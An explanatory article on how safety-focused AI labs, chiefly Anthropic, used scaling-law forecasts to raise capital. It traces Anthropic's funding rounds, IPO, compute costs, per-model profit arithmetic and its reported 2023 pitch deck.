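# How safety-focused AI labs have used scaling forecasts to raise money

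## Background: the labs, their investors and the idea of scaling

A scaling forecast is a projection of how capable, costly or profitable AI models will become as developers train them with more computing power. AI developers show these forecasts to investors because training a leading model costs far more than a young company can earn. Some of these companies were founded because of concern about what advanced AI might do. The best-documented case is Anthropic, the San Francisco developer of the Claude models. It raised $124 million in its first announced funding round in 2021, and in November 2026 it announced the close of a stock market listing of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, worth about $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). Using scaling forecasts to raise money is controversial because investors are paying for the same growth in capability that the founders have called dangerous.

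### Training runs, compute and scaling laws

A language model is essentially a very long list of adjustable numbers. During training, software hides the next word of a passage, has the model predict it, measures the error, and adjusts the numbers so that similar predictions become slightly more accurate. The software repeats this over trillions of words. The developer can then test the model, refine it with further training, and charge customers to use it.

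Compute is the computing power used to train AI models and serve them to customers. The compute for a training run is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition, on decimal numbers. A run on 10,000 chips that each perform a thousand trillion operations a second for 100 days uses about 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Labs have to pay for chips, buildings and electricity, so on the same hardware a run with ten times the FLOP costs roughly ten times as much. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, and compute was its biggest expense.

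A scaling law is a formula, fitted to the results of many training runs, that relates a model's prediction error to its size and the amount of data and compute used to train it. The error falls smoothly as these grow, so researchers can train a series of small, cheap models, fit a curve to their errors, and estimate the error of a model much larger than any they have built. Despite the name, a scaling law is an empirical regularity that has held over the range researchers have tested.

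A scaling law appeals to investors because it partly predicts what ten times the budget would buy before anyone spends the money. People who fund ordinary research cannot know this in advance. A scaling law also suggests that a lab mainly needs money, which investors can provide, to build a better model.

The scaling formula covers only prediction error, not whether a model with lower error can write working software or whether customers will pay for that software. Scaling forecasts include those further predictions, but on weaker evidence. In 2022, when Anthropic announced its second large funding round, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would explore the "predictable scaling properties" of machine learning while examining the unpredictable ways in which capabilities and safety problems emerge in large systems. By early 2026 he was describing the commercial part of the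 forecast as a threat to the company's survival, because Anthropic must order computing capacity years ahead. Hindustan Times quotes him as saying that if revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold, "then you go bankrupt".

### What "safety-focused" means, and who disputes it

A safety-focused lab is an AI developer that says reducing the risks of advanced AI is a main reason it exists, whether or not its conduct fits that purpose. Anthropic (2021) introduced itself as "an AI safety and research company". OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and two smaller start-ups, Safe Superintelligence and Conjecture, have made similar claims.

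In 2022, Anthropic argued that a safety-focused lab had reason to build the largest models because some problems appear only in large systems. Its researchers had studied sudden jumps in the performance of language models, which the company took as evidence that safety needed to be studied "at scale". By this reasoning, a large compute budget is a tool for safety research, and raising the money for it is part of the safety work.

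WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that some critics attack Amodei for pushing AI development forward so fast while issuing dire warnings about it. They gained another example in autumn 2026, when Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* reported his call for developers to slow the release of new capabilities alongside Anthropic's launch of a new model, Opus 5.5, the week before. Others in Silicon Valley make nearly the opposite complaint. A 2025 profile in Big Technology described a camp that sees Amodei as a "doomer" who wants to slow AI progress and shut out the competition. Amodei told the magazine that this charge makes him really angry, because his father died of an illness that became largely curable within a few years.

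The two complaints are compatible, since a company could move fast itself and still favour rules that hold back its rivals. On the day of the listing, in November 2026, Amodei responded by pledging to take "as long as is necessary" over training and deployment to be confident that the systems are safe. The pledge is too recent for anyone to have tested it.

### Anthropic's founding and corporate form

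Anthropic dates its founding to the beginning of 2021. Its founders included Dario Amodei, who had been OpenAI's vice president of research, and his sister Daniela Amodei, who had been its vice president of safety and policy. AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* reported that at least nine other OpenAI employees joined them. According to WGCU, the founders were concerned that OpenAI was not on a path to develop AI safely.

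In its first funding announcement, the company said its team's earlier work included GPT-3 (the OpenAI language model from which ChatGPT descends), scaling laws, a study of the growth of compute in AI, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and research on training models from human preferences. So the group that left OpenAI over safety had helped work out how performance rises with compute, and could draw on its own research when talking to investors about scaling.

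Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public benefit. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) quotes that benefit as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". The directors decide how to strike the balance, so it matters who elects them. The Tech Portal reports that the Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a single share that elects four of the seven directors. The seven co-founders, through a company named Founder LLC, hold another single share that carries 50.1% of the general vote, and public shareholders cannot outvote either the trust or the founders.

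Axios suggested in June 2026 that Anthropic's public benefit duty might lead some investors to value its stock lower. Any such discount was too small to stop the price from exceeding the company's first proposed range.

### The money, and what it was for

Start-ups raise capital in lettered rounds, beginning with a Series A. A round's "post-money" valuation is the price it puts on the whole company, including the new money.

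Anthropic's early backers were mostly wealthy individuals. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the Series A, and Amodei said then that the company expected to "concentrate on research in the immediate term". Sam Bankman-Fried, then head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led the $580 million Series B, which SiliconANGLE's *AI research company Anthropic raises $580M in funding* (2022) reported on 29 April. Anthropic had about 40 staff at the time, so the round came to over $14 million per employee. That sum is hard to explain unless much of it was for computing, and the company said it would use the money to build large-scale experimental infrastructure for studying the safety of big models.

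Anthropic's stated purpose for raising money changed in 2023, the year it released Claude. It hoped to use its Series C in May to expand its products, support businesses that deploy Claude, and further its safety research. The company did not disclose a valuation; Businessworld relayed press reports of $4.1 billion and almost $5 billion. In September, Anthropic's *Expanding access to safer AI with Amazon* announced that Amazon would invest up to $4 billion, as part of an effort to develop the industry's "most reliable and high-performing foundation models" (large general-purpose models on which other products rest). A Bloomberg report carried by Fortune (2023) still emphasized safety, saying that Anthropic had raised over $1 billion "with a pitch to make a safer kind of chatbot". Amazon invested another $4 billion in November 2024, and Fortune (2024) reported that Amazon's cloud business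 became Anthropic's "primary training partner" under the deal.

After that, the sums grew very fast. Anthropic (2025) listed next-generation AI systems as the first use of its Series E money, ahead of more compute and research on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and alignment (making models act as people intend). For the Series F, Anthropic (2025) listed capacity to meet demand from businesses first. Anthropic (2026) did not include safety research among the uses it named for the Series G, but Anthropic (2026) listed it first again for the Series H.

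The 2022 announcement describes large models as something to study, and the announcements from 2023 on also describe them as products to sell. Amodei had already spoken in 2021 of building more capable systems and then deploying them. The word order of press releases is weak evidence of priorities, and none of these announcements includes a breakdown of how the money would be spent.

Anthropic's stock market listing came last, with shares priced on 18 November 2026 and trading from the next day. Early reports put the total at $107.3 billion, but the underwriting banks then used their option to buy another 147 million shares. Nairametrics' *Anthropic IPO proceeds hit $93.5 billion as underwriters exercise extra share option* (2026) puts the final proceeds at $93.5 billion from the public offering and about $26 billion from a private sale of shares to seven technology companies. Anthropic received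 $91.6 billion of the money from the public offering, and existing shareholders received the rest.

| Date | Event | Amount | Valuation | Stated purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | Series A | $124 million | Not announced | Computationally intensive research on steerable, interpretable and robust systems | Anthropic |
| April 2022 | Series B | $580 million | Not announced | Experimental infrastructure for studying the safety of large models | Anthropic, SiliconANGLE |
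| May 2023 | Series C | $450 million | Press reports of $4.1 billion to almost $5 billion | Products, business customers, safety research | Anthropic, Businessworld |
| September 2023 | Amazon investment | Up to $4 billion | Not announced | High-performing foundation models, with Amazon's chips and cloud | Anthropic |
| November 2024 | Second Amazon investment | $4 billion | Not announced | Training and deploying future models on Amazon's chips | Fortune |
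| March 2025 | Series E | $3.5 billion | $61.5 billion | Next-generation systems, compute, interpretability and alignment research, expansion abroad | Anthropic |
| September 2025 | Series F | $13 billion | $183 billion | Capacity for business demand, safety research, expansion abroad | Anthropic |
| February 2026 | Series G | $30 billion | $380 billion | Frontier research, products, infrastructure | Anthropic |
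| May 2026 | Series H | $65 billion | $965 billion | Safety and interpretability research, compute, products and partnerships | Anthropic |
| November 2026 | Stock market listing at $83 a share, with private sale | $93.5 billion, plus $26 billion | About $1.1 trillion on existing shares, $1.5 trillion fully diluted | "A stronger financial position", in Amodei's words | Nairametrics, The Tech Portal, WGCU |

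The listing has two valuations because the higher one also counts shares that do not exist yet but that employees and lenders have a right to receive.

Adding up the amounts in the table does not give an accurate total. The Series H figure includes $15 billion that large cloud companies had already committed, and the Series G figure includes part of an earlier commitment from Microsoft and Nvidia. The table omits Google's direct investments, which Data Center Dynamics lists as $300 million in 2022, $2 billion in 2023 and $1 billion in January 2025. It also omits whatever funding came between the Series C and the Series E. Founder Lodge's *Anthropic*, a start-up directory entry, lists $750 million in December 2023 without naming a round or an investor, but it also counts the Series B twice.

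Amazon and Google are also unusual investors because they sell Anthropic its computing power. By the time of the listing, according to Hindustan Times, Amazon had invested about $18 billion and Anthropic had committed to spend $110 billion with Amazon through 2036. Such investors gain from a plan to use more compute even before the plan makes Anthropic profitable. Critics call these arrangements circular deals.

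### Pitch decks, prospectuses and run rates

Evidence about what Anthropic told investors comes mainly from two kinds of document. One is the pitch deck, a set of slides that a private company shows to chosen investors, usually in confidence. The company decides what goes in, no regulator reviews it beforehand, and outsiders learn of it only if somebody leaks it, as happened with Anthropic's 2023 deck. The public then sees only the parts that journalists chose to quote.

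A prospectus, which in the United States forms part of a filing called an S-1, is for anyone who might buy the shares. Anthropic confidentially submitted a draft to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, on 1 June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Reuters saw a copy in September. The public version followed on 26 October, and SEC rules then required the company to wait until 10 November to start its roadshow, the meetings at which it pitches the shares (FutureSearch, *On what date will Anthropic price its initial public offering (IPO)?*). A prospectus must contain financial statements and a list of risks, which for Anthropic ran to about 94 pages by Mint's count. US law forbids fraud in both decks and prospectuses, but buyers can more easily sue over false statements in a prospectus. Companies also tend to leave revenue projections out of an IPO prospectus, because the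 legal protection for forward-looking statements does not cover IPOs, so one would expect to find the bolder forecasts in a deck.

The two kinds of document also tend to measure sales differently. Private companies usually quote a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a year. A company that takes in $1 billion in a month has a run rate of $12 billion, whatever it earns in the other eleven months. A prospectus reports what the company earned over the whole period. The gap is wide for a fast-growing company. Anthropic gave its run rate at the start of 2025 as about $1 billion, but its revenue for all of 2024 was $386 million, according to figures that Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* took from the filing. Its run rate passed $5 billion in August 2025, and its revenue for that whole year was $4.59 billion.

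A run rate can still be accurate. In May 2026 Anthropic claimed a run rate of more than $47 billion. Its revenue for April to June was $11.6 billion, or $46.4 billion annualized, so the claim described the company's pace that spring quite accurately. But a reader who took it for the past year's sales would have been badly wrong. Anthropic's revenue for the twelve months to the end of June 2026 was about $19.7 billion, based on the half-year and full-year figures in the filing.

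## How a scaling law becomes a request for money

A scaling law relates a model's prediction error to compute, but investors want to know what return they will get on their money. To connect the two, a lab makes five claims: more compute will lower the error, the lab can get enough chips to supply that compute, it can pay for the chips, a model with lower error will be more useful, and customers will pay enough for the extra usefulness. The evidence is strongest for the first claim and gets weaker for the later ones.

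### Error against compute

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained language models of many sizes, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and fitted curves to the results. Several of them, including Amodei, later founded Anthropic. Their measure of error, which researchers call loss, is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next. If a lab divides its compute budget C sensibly between a bigger model and more data, the total error L is roughly

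L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

where C₀ is a constant fitted to the data. Ten times the compute multiplies the total error by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, which is a cut of about 11%. Three tenfold increases in a row cut it by 29%. Halving it takes about a million times the compute.

The trend held across eight orders of magnitude of compute, and Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of deviation from it at the largest amounts they tested. They added that performance "must flatten out eventually", because their formula lets the error approach zero and nobody can predict text perfectly.

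Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters and fitted a formula that includes a floor:

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the error that an ideal predictor would still make. The other two terms are the reducible error, which shrinks as the model and its training data grow. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so a lab with ten times the compute can make both N and D about 3.2 times larger.

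Hoffmann and colleagues tested their results by building Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. By their formula, ten times the compute would cut Chinchilla's reducible error by about 29% but its total error by only about 4%, from 1.94 to 1.86. The typical (geometric average) probability that the model gives to the correct next token would rise from about 14.4% to 15.5%, and even an ideal predictor would reach only about 18.5%. The same tenfold increase in compute can therefore appear as an 11%, 29% or 4% improvement, depending on the formula and on whether one counts the irreducible error.

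Hoffmann and colleagues also changed the advice on how to use more compute. The 2020 paper recommended that a lab with ten times the compute make its model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much data. The 2022 paper found that both should grow in equal proportion. The team's model, Chinchilla, used the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters, and beat it on nearly every test at a quarter of the size. Developers who followed the 2020 advice had therefore wasted a good deal of money on oversized models. Error still fell with compute, which could reassure an investor, but a rival with a better training method can evidently make up for a smaller budget.

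The revised law is not exact either. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, disputes its confidence intervals, one of which put an exponent between 0.454 and 0.455. Hoffmann and colleagues had only two comparable large-scale runs and noticed some curvature that their formula leaves out. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the Hoffmann team's rule of thumb, about 20 tokens per parameter, is optimal only for minimizing training error on a fixed training budget. A company that also has to serve customers may do better with a smaller model trained for much longer, because smaller models are cheaper to run.

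### Compute against hardware, and hardware against dollars

Converting compute into hardware is mostly arithmetic. Training Chinchilla took about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP, which the 10,000 chips in the earlier example could do in about 16 hours at full speed. In practice, chips run below their rated speed. A lab also has to find enough data. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model with one trillion parameters would need about 21 trillion tokens, and one with ten trillion parameters about 216 trillion.

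The chips also need data centres. In February 2026, Amodei told Dwarkesh Patel in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Dario Amodei* that a data centre takes a year or two to build and reserve. He estimated that the industry was building 10 to 15 gigawatts of capacity that year, that this amount was growing about threefold a year, and that each gigawatt cost $10 billion to $15 billion a year.

Better chips give investors more computation per dollar. But in a 2023 interview with the venture capital firm a16z, Amodei attributed the particularly big jump in speed of Nvidia's H100 chip to a move to lower precision, meaning arithmetic on shorter numbers. Chip designers can shorten numbers only so far, so they can't repeat that gain indefinitely. When asked what would keep the scaling laws going, Amodei said the biggest factor was that "more money is being poured into it".

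### A thousand times the compute

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety*, published on 8 March 2023, is mainly an argument about safety, but a footnote forecasts "around a 1000x increase" within five years in the compute behind the largest training runs. Anthropic derived the figure from the falling price of compute and developers' growing spending on it. The forecast covers the largest models from any developer, whereas in its 2023 pitch deck the company gave a compute figure for a model it planned to build itself. The forecast runs to March 2028, so it is too early to say whether it is right.

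A thousandfold increase over five years is about fourfold a year. That was a fairly cautious forecast, because according to the same post, growth was tenfold a year in the mid-2010s.

By the 2020 formula, a thousandfold increase in compute would cut total error by only 29%. Anthropic argued that such an increase mattered by comparing it with earlier ones. It estimated that about 250 times more compute accounted for most of the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and that another factor of 50 separated the original GPT-3 from the best models of 2023. A further factor of 1,000 would be larger than either, and "many of us" felt it could lead to human-level performance on most tasks. Anthropic called this an "imperfect method" that relied on informed intuition, though it put its frankest account of the argument's weakness in a footnote. It claimed only a greater than 10% likelihood of broadly human-level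 AI within a decade.

Someone would have to pay for this compute. In an April 2024 episode of The Ezra Klein Show, *What if Dario Amodei Is Right About A.I.?*, Amodei recalled that he and his colleagues at OpenAI had projected what would happen if a developer spent $100 million, $1 billion or $10 billion on a model instead of the $10,000 they were spending. He said that GPT-1, from 2018, had used about 100,000 times less compute than the models of 2024.

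These recollections allow a rough check on the 2023 forecast. If the cost of a leading model rose 10,000-fold, from $10,000 to $100 million, while its compute rose 100,000-fold, then a dollar bought about ten times as much compute in 2024 as in 2018. At that pace, a dollar would buy about seven times as much after five years. A lab that also raised its budget from $100 million to $10 billion would get about 700 times the compute, reasonably close to the forecast's 1,000. Anthropic was in effect predicting that somebody would spend at least $10 billion on a single model by 2028.

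Amodei gave dates for these sums in the a16z interview, in a conversation with Ezra Klein that The Decoder quoted, and in a long interview later in 2024 that Marketing AI Institute summarized.

| When he spoke | Models at the time | Next step | After that | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | About $100 million | About $1 billion in 2024 | Several billion dollars, perhaps $10 billion, in 2025 | a16z |
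| April 2024 | About $100 million | Closer to $1 billion for models due in late 2024 or early 2025 | $5 billion or $10 billion in 2025 and 2026 | The Decoder |
| Later in 2024 | About $1 billion | A few billion dollars in 2025 | Perhaps over $10 billion in 2026, with ambitions for $100 billion clusters by 2027 | Marketing AI Institute |

By his own account, the $1 billion model arrived about on time, while the $10 billion model slipped from 2025 to 2026. Outsiders cannot easily check either claim, because Anthropic's reported spending on compute includes the cost of serving customers and isn't broken down by training run.

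### Error against useful capability

Each tenfold increase in spending cuts error by, at best, the same percentage as the previous one. Paying for the next increase therefore makes sense only if small cuts in error are worth a great deal.

A small reduction in a model's error sometimes comes with a large gain in test scores. By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, Chinchilla's total error was only about 3% lower than Gopher's. Yet Chinchilla averaged 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. A group of competitive forecasters had expected the best model in June 2023, more than a year after Chinchilla's release, to score 63.4%. On BIG-bench, another collection of tests, Chinchilla scored 65.1% and Gopher 54.4%.

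The gains were uneven, however. Chinchilla did worse than Gopher in four MMLU subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic, and no better in two others, so its lower error would not have helped a customer who needed formal logic.

Amodei made a similar point in an earlier interview for the Dwarkesh Podcast, where he compared scaling to weather, in which one can predict statistical averages but not the weather on a particular day. He gave the example of addition. As models improve, the probability they assign to the right answer may climb from one in a million to one in a thousand while a user still sees only wrong answers. Then the share of correct answers rises sharply. Researchers who track the probabilities have some warning of this jump, which buyers can't get from the answers alone.

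"Ten times more capable" has no agreed unit, so a forecast of ten times the compute is not a forecast of a model ten times more capable. Ten times the compute cuts total error by 11% or less, and an exam score of 60% cannot rise tenfold. Counting how many tasks a model finishes, how long those tasks would take a person, or what a customer would pay for them would each give a different multiple. A company raising money has an incentive to choose a flattering measure.

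Changes in how labs train models have made prediction even harder. After training a model to predict the next word, labs now use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. In 2026, Patel told Amodei that the older method had well-known public trends but that "there's no publicly known scaling law" for reinforcement learning. Amodei replied that other companies had published results from mathematics contests in which scores rose in proportion to the logarithm of training time, and that Anthropic saw the same pattern across a wide variety of tasks.

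If he is right, this is better evidence for an investor than the 2020 law, because it connects training directly to performance on tasks. But the broader claim rests on his word, and under a logarithmic trend, spending must still rise tenfold for each equal gain in score. He was most confident about work that a computer can check, such as code, and admitted a little uncertainty about tasks like planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

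### Capability against revenue

Amodei gave his fullest public account of how capability turns into revenue in August 2025, on Cheeky Pint, a podcast hosted by Stripe co-founder John Collison. He gave the example of spending ten times more on a model and improving it from a smart undergraduate to a smart PhD student. When he asks a pharmaceutical company how much more the better model is worth, he said, the answer is often about ten times as much. He suggested that the value of different kinds of work follows a power law, like the levels of a company's organization chart, and that better models can do the more valuable work.

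This claim is very strong when combined with the scaling law. Ten times the compute cuts total error by 11% in Kaplan and colleagues' formula, so revenue would have to grow tenfold each time error fell by 11%, which means it would grow as the twentieth power of one divided by the error. Nothing in the scaling papers implies such a relationship, and Amodei spoke only of "some transfer curve".

He had a record of growth. He recalled that in 2023 some investors dismissed his forecast of $100 million in first-year revenue as crazy. Fortune (2026) reported that by February 2026 Anthropic was claiming its revenue run rate had grown tenfold in each of three years, to $14 billion.

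The record fits his theory, but it would also fit others. Amodei told Collison that large companies are so slow to adopt new technology that their use of even the models of the day could be 100 times greater than it was. If so, Anthropic could have grown quickly for years without improving its models. That would be good news for investors, but it makes it hard to tell how much of the growth came from spending more on training. As Patel told Amodei, a lab's margin also depends on how good the alternatives are, so a lab can improve its model and still earn less if rivals improve faster.

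### How each model can profit while the company loses money

A lab on this path would report larger losses every year even as its revenue grew tenfold. Amodei explained this to Collison with an example he called cartoonish. A company spends $100 million to train a model in 2023, and the model brings in $200 million in 2024. In 2024 the company also spends $1 billion on the next model, which brings in $2 billion in 2025. In 2025 it spends $10 billion on the one after that.

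| Year | Revenue from the previous year's model | Cost of training the next model | Company's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | None | $100 million | $100 million loss |
| 2024 | $200 million | $1 billion | $800 million loss |
| 2025 | $2 billion | $10 billion | $8 billion loss |

Amodei argued that each model would be profitable if it were treated as its own company. In his example, the company that trains the models looks worse each year, even though every model that has reached the market has earned twice what it cost to train. These figures are not from Anthropic's accounts. Fortune reported that Anthropic was on pace to burn $2.8 billion in cash in 2025.

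The example leaves out the cost of serving customers. Amodei included that cost in a similar example he gave Patel in 2026, in which a model costs $1 billion to train and $1 billion to serve, and earns $4 billion, for a profit of $2 billion. The company spends $10 billion on the next model and so loses $7 billion.

Let k be what a model earns, after the cost of serving it, for each dollar spent on training it, and let g be the next model's training cost divided by this one's. A model is profitable if k is greater than 1, but the company is also paying to train the next model, so it is profitable only if k is greater than g. In Amodei's examples, k is 2 or 3 and g is 10, so the company will lose money until the growth in training costs slows to twofold or threefold a year.

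The rule assumes that k stays the same as models become more expensive, which is the same doubtful claim about capability and revenue. Suppose each tenfold increase in training cost brings in only five times the revenue. In the Collison example, the $100 million model still earns $200 million, but the $1 billion model earns $1 billion and only breaks even, and the $10 billion model earns $5 billion, half of what it cost.

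The company's overall profit also depends far more on the latest model than on all the earlier ones together. By the end of 2025, the company in the example has spent $8.9 billion more than it has taken in, and its $10 billion model has earned nothing yet. If that model earns $20 billion and the company then stops training, it finishes $11.1 billion ahead. If the model earns only $2 billion, like the one before it, the company finishes $6.9 billion behind, although both of its earlier models were profitable. Amodei acknowledged to Collison that models might stop getting better at some point, and that there would then be a one-time "overhang" of money spent for nothing.

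Critics object that a lab cannot stop training new models. Dubach argues in *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* that if AI companies stop releasing better models, open-source alternatives will catch up at substantially lower cost. On this view, the next model is part of the cost of staying in business, and leaving it out makes a lab's finances look better than they are. Patel similarly told Amodei that a lab that stopped would make a profit for two months and then lose its margins.

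Amodei agreed that training the next model is a big part of the business, but said training costs cannot keep growing so quickly. He said compute was growing about threefold a year, while he expected even an AI-driven economy to grow by only 10% to 20%, so the money would eventually run out. He expected a few firms to remain by then, with products different enough to keep their margins, as in cloud computing.

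His per-model accounts are arithmetically sound and explain past losses well, but future profits depend on that forecast about competition, which is much harder to check.

### If revenue arrives a year late

A scaling law contains no dates, so a lab can't use it to predict when customers will be ready to pay. The lab has to order compute a year or two ahead, so misjudging the timing can cost as much as misjudging the technology.

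Amodei gave Patel an example of this danger in remarks that Fortune (2026) reported on 14 February. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $10 billion at the start of 2026. If it kept growing tenfold a year, it would reach $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027. A company that trusted this forecast could order $1 trillion a year of compute, starting at the end of 2027. But if revenue reached only $800 billion, he said, "there's no hedge on earth" that could save the company from bankruptcy.

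The table below compares that order with one for $300 billion a year, a figure Amodei also mentioned. It uses the assumptions of a toy model he gave Patel, in which half of the compute serves customers and each dollar of that compute supports $3 of revenue. The smaller order can therefore support at most $450 billion of revenue. The results are annual rates at the end of 2027 and include only compute costs.

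| Growth from $10 billion | Demand at the end of 2027 | Result with $1 trillion of compute | Result with $300 billion of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold a year | $1 trillion | Breaks even | $150 billion surplus |
| Slightly below tenfold | $800 billion | $200 billion shortfall | $150 billion surplus |
| Fivefold a year | $250 billion | $750 billion shortfall | $50 billion shortfall |
| Tenfold a year, but a year late | $100 billion | $900 billion shortfall | $200 billion shortfall |

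In the last case, the forecast is wrong only about the date, and demand grows tenfold over the following year. The company with the large order would take in about $390 billion that year and owe $1 trillion. The gap of about $610 billion is roughly five times what Anthropic raised in its 2026 listing and the private sale alongside it. The company with the small order would take in about $310 billion and roughly break even.

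The company with the small order also takes a risk, because it will have to turn away more than half of its demand if growth arrives on schedule. Patel pressed Amodei on this, saying the extra compute would matter if a competitor was buying it. Amodei agreed there was some gain but said the competitor might go bankrupt first. He said Anthropic had bought enough to do well if growth was strong, but not enough to capture a full tenfold increase.

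The $1 trillion order is also more an illustration than a real option. At $10 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt, it would buy 67 to 100 gigawatts, and Amodei expected the whole industry to build only 30 to 40 in 2027.

In early 2026 demand exceeded the forecast, and Anthropic's run rate passed $47 billion by May. In Amodei's model, a lab that underestimates demand makes a profit but has less compute left for research, while a lab that overestimates demand loses money but has plenty of compute for research. According to *Inside Anthropic’s $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, Anthropic's chief financial officer spends 30% to 40% of his time on compute strategy.

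The timing problem gives a lab another reason to sell shares. The lab must pay for compute even if customers arrive later than it predicted, but shareholders cannot demand their money back. Raising more money from them lets the lab order more compute and survive a wrong prediction. It may therefore need to raise a great deal of capital even if it doubts its own timeline.

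## Anthropic's 2023 pitch deck and its numbers

In early April 2023, the month after Anthropic released Claude, the technology news site TechCrunch reported on a pitch deck the company had prepared for its Series C round. According to TechCrunch, Anthropic was seeking up to $5 billion over two years to compete with OpenAI and enter more than a dozen industries. It planned to build a model named "Claude-Next" that would be ten times more capable than the most powerful AI of the day, and expected to spend $1 billion on it over 18 months.

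Anthropic had raised $704 million in its first two rounds, according to AIwire's *AI Startup Anthropic Pursues $5B Investment for OpenAI Showdown* (2023), so the $5 billion it now sought was about seven times as much.

### Which words are Anthropic's

The full deck is not public. TechCrunch quoted a handful of phrases from it and paraphrased the rest, and other outlets relied on TechCrunch's article. The table separates the quotations from the paraphrases. GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the chips most labs use to train their models.

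| Subject | Quoted from the deck | Reporters' paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| The model | "frontier model", "next-gen algorithm for AI self-teaching" | Ten times more capable than the best AI then available |
| Compute | "tens of thousands of GPUs" | On the order of 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Spending | Nothing | $1 billion over 18 months |
| Fundraising | "confidential investor" | Up to $5 billion over two years; $300 million in the current round at a $4.1 billion valuation, half of it already raised |
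| Uses | "These models could begin to automate large portions of the economy" | Assistants that answer email, do research and generate art and books |

TechCrunch also quoted a prediction that the developers in the lead by 2025/26 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up" afterwards.

Reporters directly quoted only one of the pitch deck's figures for the model and its cost, the imprecise "tens of thousands of GPUs." They paraphrased the others, so if one of those looks odd, the mistake could be Anthropic's or a reporter's.

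The paraphrases also changed as the story spread. AIwire wrote that Claude-Next would be ten times "more powerful" and would cost a billion dollars to develop. The Neuron's newsletter *Anthropic wants how much $$!?* described a model "10x better" than anything in existence, $1 billion of spending over 18 months, and a need for up to $5 billion over two to three years instead of two. AIwire's billion is the cost of developing one model, while The Neuron's is spending by the company, which is closer to TechCrunch's version and fits the arithmetic better.

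"Self-teaching" referred to constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of having a model criticize and revise its own answers according to a written list of principles. Anthropic said this made Claude less harmful and easier to steer than ChatGPT. The deck therefore presented the company's best-known safety technique as a feature of the product investors would be paying for.

The round's valuation was conservative compared with the deck's plans. AIwire cited a Financial Times report that Google had paid between $300 million and $400 million for about 10% of Anthropic, which implies a valuation of $3 billion to $4 billion. New investors were therefore paying only slightly more than Google had for the same stake. In May, Anthropic closed the round at $450 million, 50% more than the deck's target.

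### The "2022 deck"

Newsletters have circulated another deck, which they present as older. In *Anthropic's 2022 Pitch Deck Just Leaked*, Dominguez (2026) offered paying subscribers ten slides that he said Anthropic had used before its $580 million Series B. The same slides appeared that July in another of his newsletters, The AI Corner (2026).

Dominguez dates the deck inconsistently, placing it in "late 2022" but also before the Series B, which Anthropic announced in April 2022. He says the company had 100 employees, but it had about 40 at the time of that round. He also says it had already raised $1 billion, which is more than the Series A and Series B combined.

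The slides could still be genuine. Google's $300 million and the $704 million from the first two rounds add up to almost exactly $1 billion, so the slides may date from after Google's investment, in late 2022 or early 2023. In that case, they would be an early pitch for the Series C, and Anthropic would not have used them to raise its FTX money.

The date matters because Dominguez concludes from the slides that Anthropic "led with safety, not capability". If the slides predate the Series B, they would support the view that the company changed its pitch between 2022 and 2023. If they came from early 2023, Anthropic was making both pitches within a few months of each other. Until someone establishes where the slides came from, they are poor evidence for either account.

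### The compute figure

TechCrunch wrongly described 10²⁵ FLOP as several orders of magnitude larger than even the biggest models of the time. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so "several" should mean a thousandfold or more.

The deck's comparison can be checked with the rule that training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens, which comes to 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models*, a database from a research group that tracks computing trends in AI, also puts GPT-3 at roughly the 10²³ scale. PaLM, which Google described in 2022, has 540 billion parameters and trained on about 780 billion tokens, or 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The planned model, at 10²⁵ FLOP, therefore needed about 30 times the compute of GPT-3 and four times that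 of PaLM. It would have needed a thousand times the compute of the biggest existing model only if that model had used 10²² FLOP, about a thirtieth of what GPT-3 used in 2020.

OpenAI had released GPT-4 about three weeks before the article appeared. OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's training compute, but Epoch AI later estimated it at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the likely hardware and length of the run. If that estimate is right, Claude-Next as reported would have used about half as much compute as GPT-4, which anyone could already pay to use.

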